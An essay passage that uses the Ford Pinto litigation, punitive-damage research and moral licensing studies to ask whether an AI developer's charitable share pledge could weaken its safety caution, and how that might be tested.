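*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* is the case most people remember as having such a document. In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and the car behind ran into it. The petrol tank caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. Trial evidence showed that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the tank's weakness, and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have made it safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

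In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld that amount in 1981. The court said compensation alone was not enough because a manufacturer might find it more profitable to treat compensation as "a part of the cost of doing business" than to repair the defect.

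The jury had refused to let Ford buy the right to cause burns by paying for them, but it is less clear that the final award prevented this. Making the changes, at $15.30 per car, to the 1.5 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million. The jury's $125 million award was far more than that, but the final $3.5 million was far less, so a company that cared only about money and expected few such lawsuits could still have left the tank unchanged.

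People remember the Ford analysis that the magazine *Mother Jones* published in 1977, which valued a death at $200,000 and a serious burn at $67,000. On those figures, preventing 180 deaths, 180 burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles was worth $49.5 million, while fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular account of the analysis in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Ford wrote the analysis for the federal road safety agency, using the agency's own value for a life. It covered fires in rollovers of any maker's cars, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. The *Grimshaw* jury never saw it, but the appeal court concluded from other evidence that Ford had put off repairs after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

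Mock jurors react to this kind of calculation much as Tetlock would predict. The economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people accounts of a car maker that decided against a safety improvement. They awarded higher punitive damages if the company had first compared the improvement's cost with the value of the lives at stake. They awarded even more if the company had used a higher value for a life, although doing so should make a company more careful.

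This reaction protects the idea that lives are not for sale, but it also gives companies a reason not to analyse risks. William Saunders wants AI developers to set out the risks and benefits of their systems in writing before they proceed, but a lawyer who had read Viscusi might advise them not to. Courts could reduce the problem by punishing the decision to leave people in danger and treating the analysis as evidence of what the company knew, not as an offence in itself.

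Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978, four months after the $125 million verdict. By then, the road safety agency had been investigating since 1977, had told Ford in May that the tank was defective, and was about to hold a public hearing. Any of these could have led to the recall without the verdict.

In 1980 Ford stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto. The maximum fine was $30,000. Ford spent far more than that on its defence and was acquitted. It clearly saw more at stake than the fine, but this doesn't prove that the company felt any shame, because a conviction could have damaged its reputation and helped people who were suing it elsewhere.

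### How to tell what a pledge does to caution

None of this evidence concerns a voluntary gift by a company. The nearest research is on moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong reported in 2013 that, among 49 large American companies, those with better records of social responsibility went on to behave less responsibly. The pattern was stronger at companies whose chief executive made a point of appearing moral.

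A larger study suggests that harm may lead companies to do good, rather than the reverse. In 2012, Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon looked at nearly 3,000 companies and found that those that did more harm also did more good, apparently to make up for it. A company that expects trouble may start giving before the trouble becomes public. An observer who looked only at the dates would then wrongly conclude that the giving led to the harm.

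It is also hard to tell whether an AI pledge changes a developer's conduct. Anthropic announced its fund about a month before its shares began trading. If it tests its models less thoroughly in 2027, the cause could be the pledge, pressure from new shareholders, a faster rival or better tests that take less time. If it becomes more careful, the cause could be lawsuits and regulators. Comparing it with developers that have made no pledge won't help much, since there are only a few leading developers and they differ in many other ways.

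A pledge of shares could plausibly reduce caution even if no one feels entitled to impose the risk. An employee who has promised her shares to malaria charities may think that a delayed launch will lower the share price, leaving the charities with less money to save lives. The more she cares about the charities, the more the delay will trouble her. Someone who meant to spend the money on a boat could find it easier to wait. But a pledge could also increase caution, for example by attracting staff who care about the public and would object loudly to a reckless launch.

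Researchers could test some of this directly by giving a developer's safety reviewers the same report on a fictional model, reminding a randomly chosen half of them about the company's pledge, and seeing which half was more willing to approve the release. The same experiment would work with regulators, and there is some reason to expect an effect there. Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich found in 2015 that companies with better records of social responsibility received lighter penalties in American foreign bribery cases, after accounting for the size of the bribe.

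Outside the laboratory, the most useful evidence would be records that a developer can't easily rewrite later. Before it knows whether a model will meet its conditions for delay, the developer could publish those conditions. It could then let an outside body record each exception and the managers' reasons for it. If exceptions became more common after a pledge, and managers cited the fund as a reason to go ahead, that would be good evidence that the pledge had weakened restraint. If managers kept delaying models even when the delay visibly reduced the fund's value, outsiders would have a reason to trust the company.
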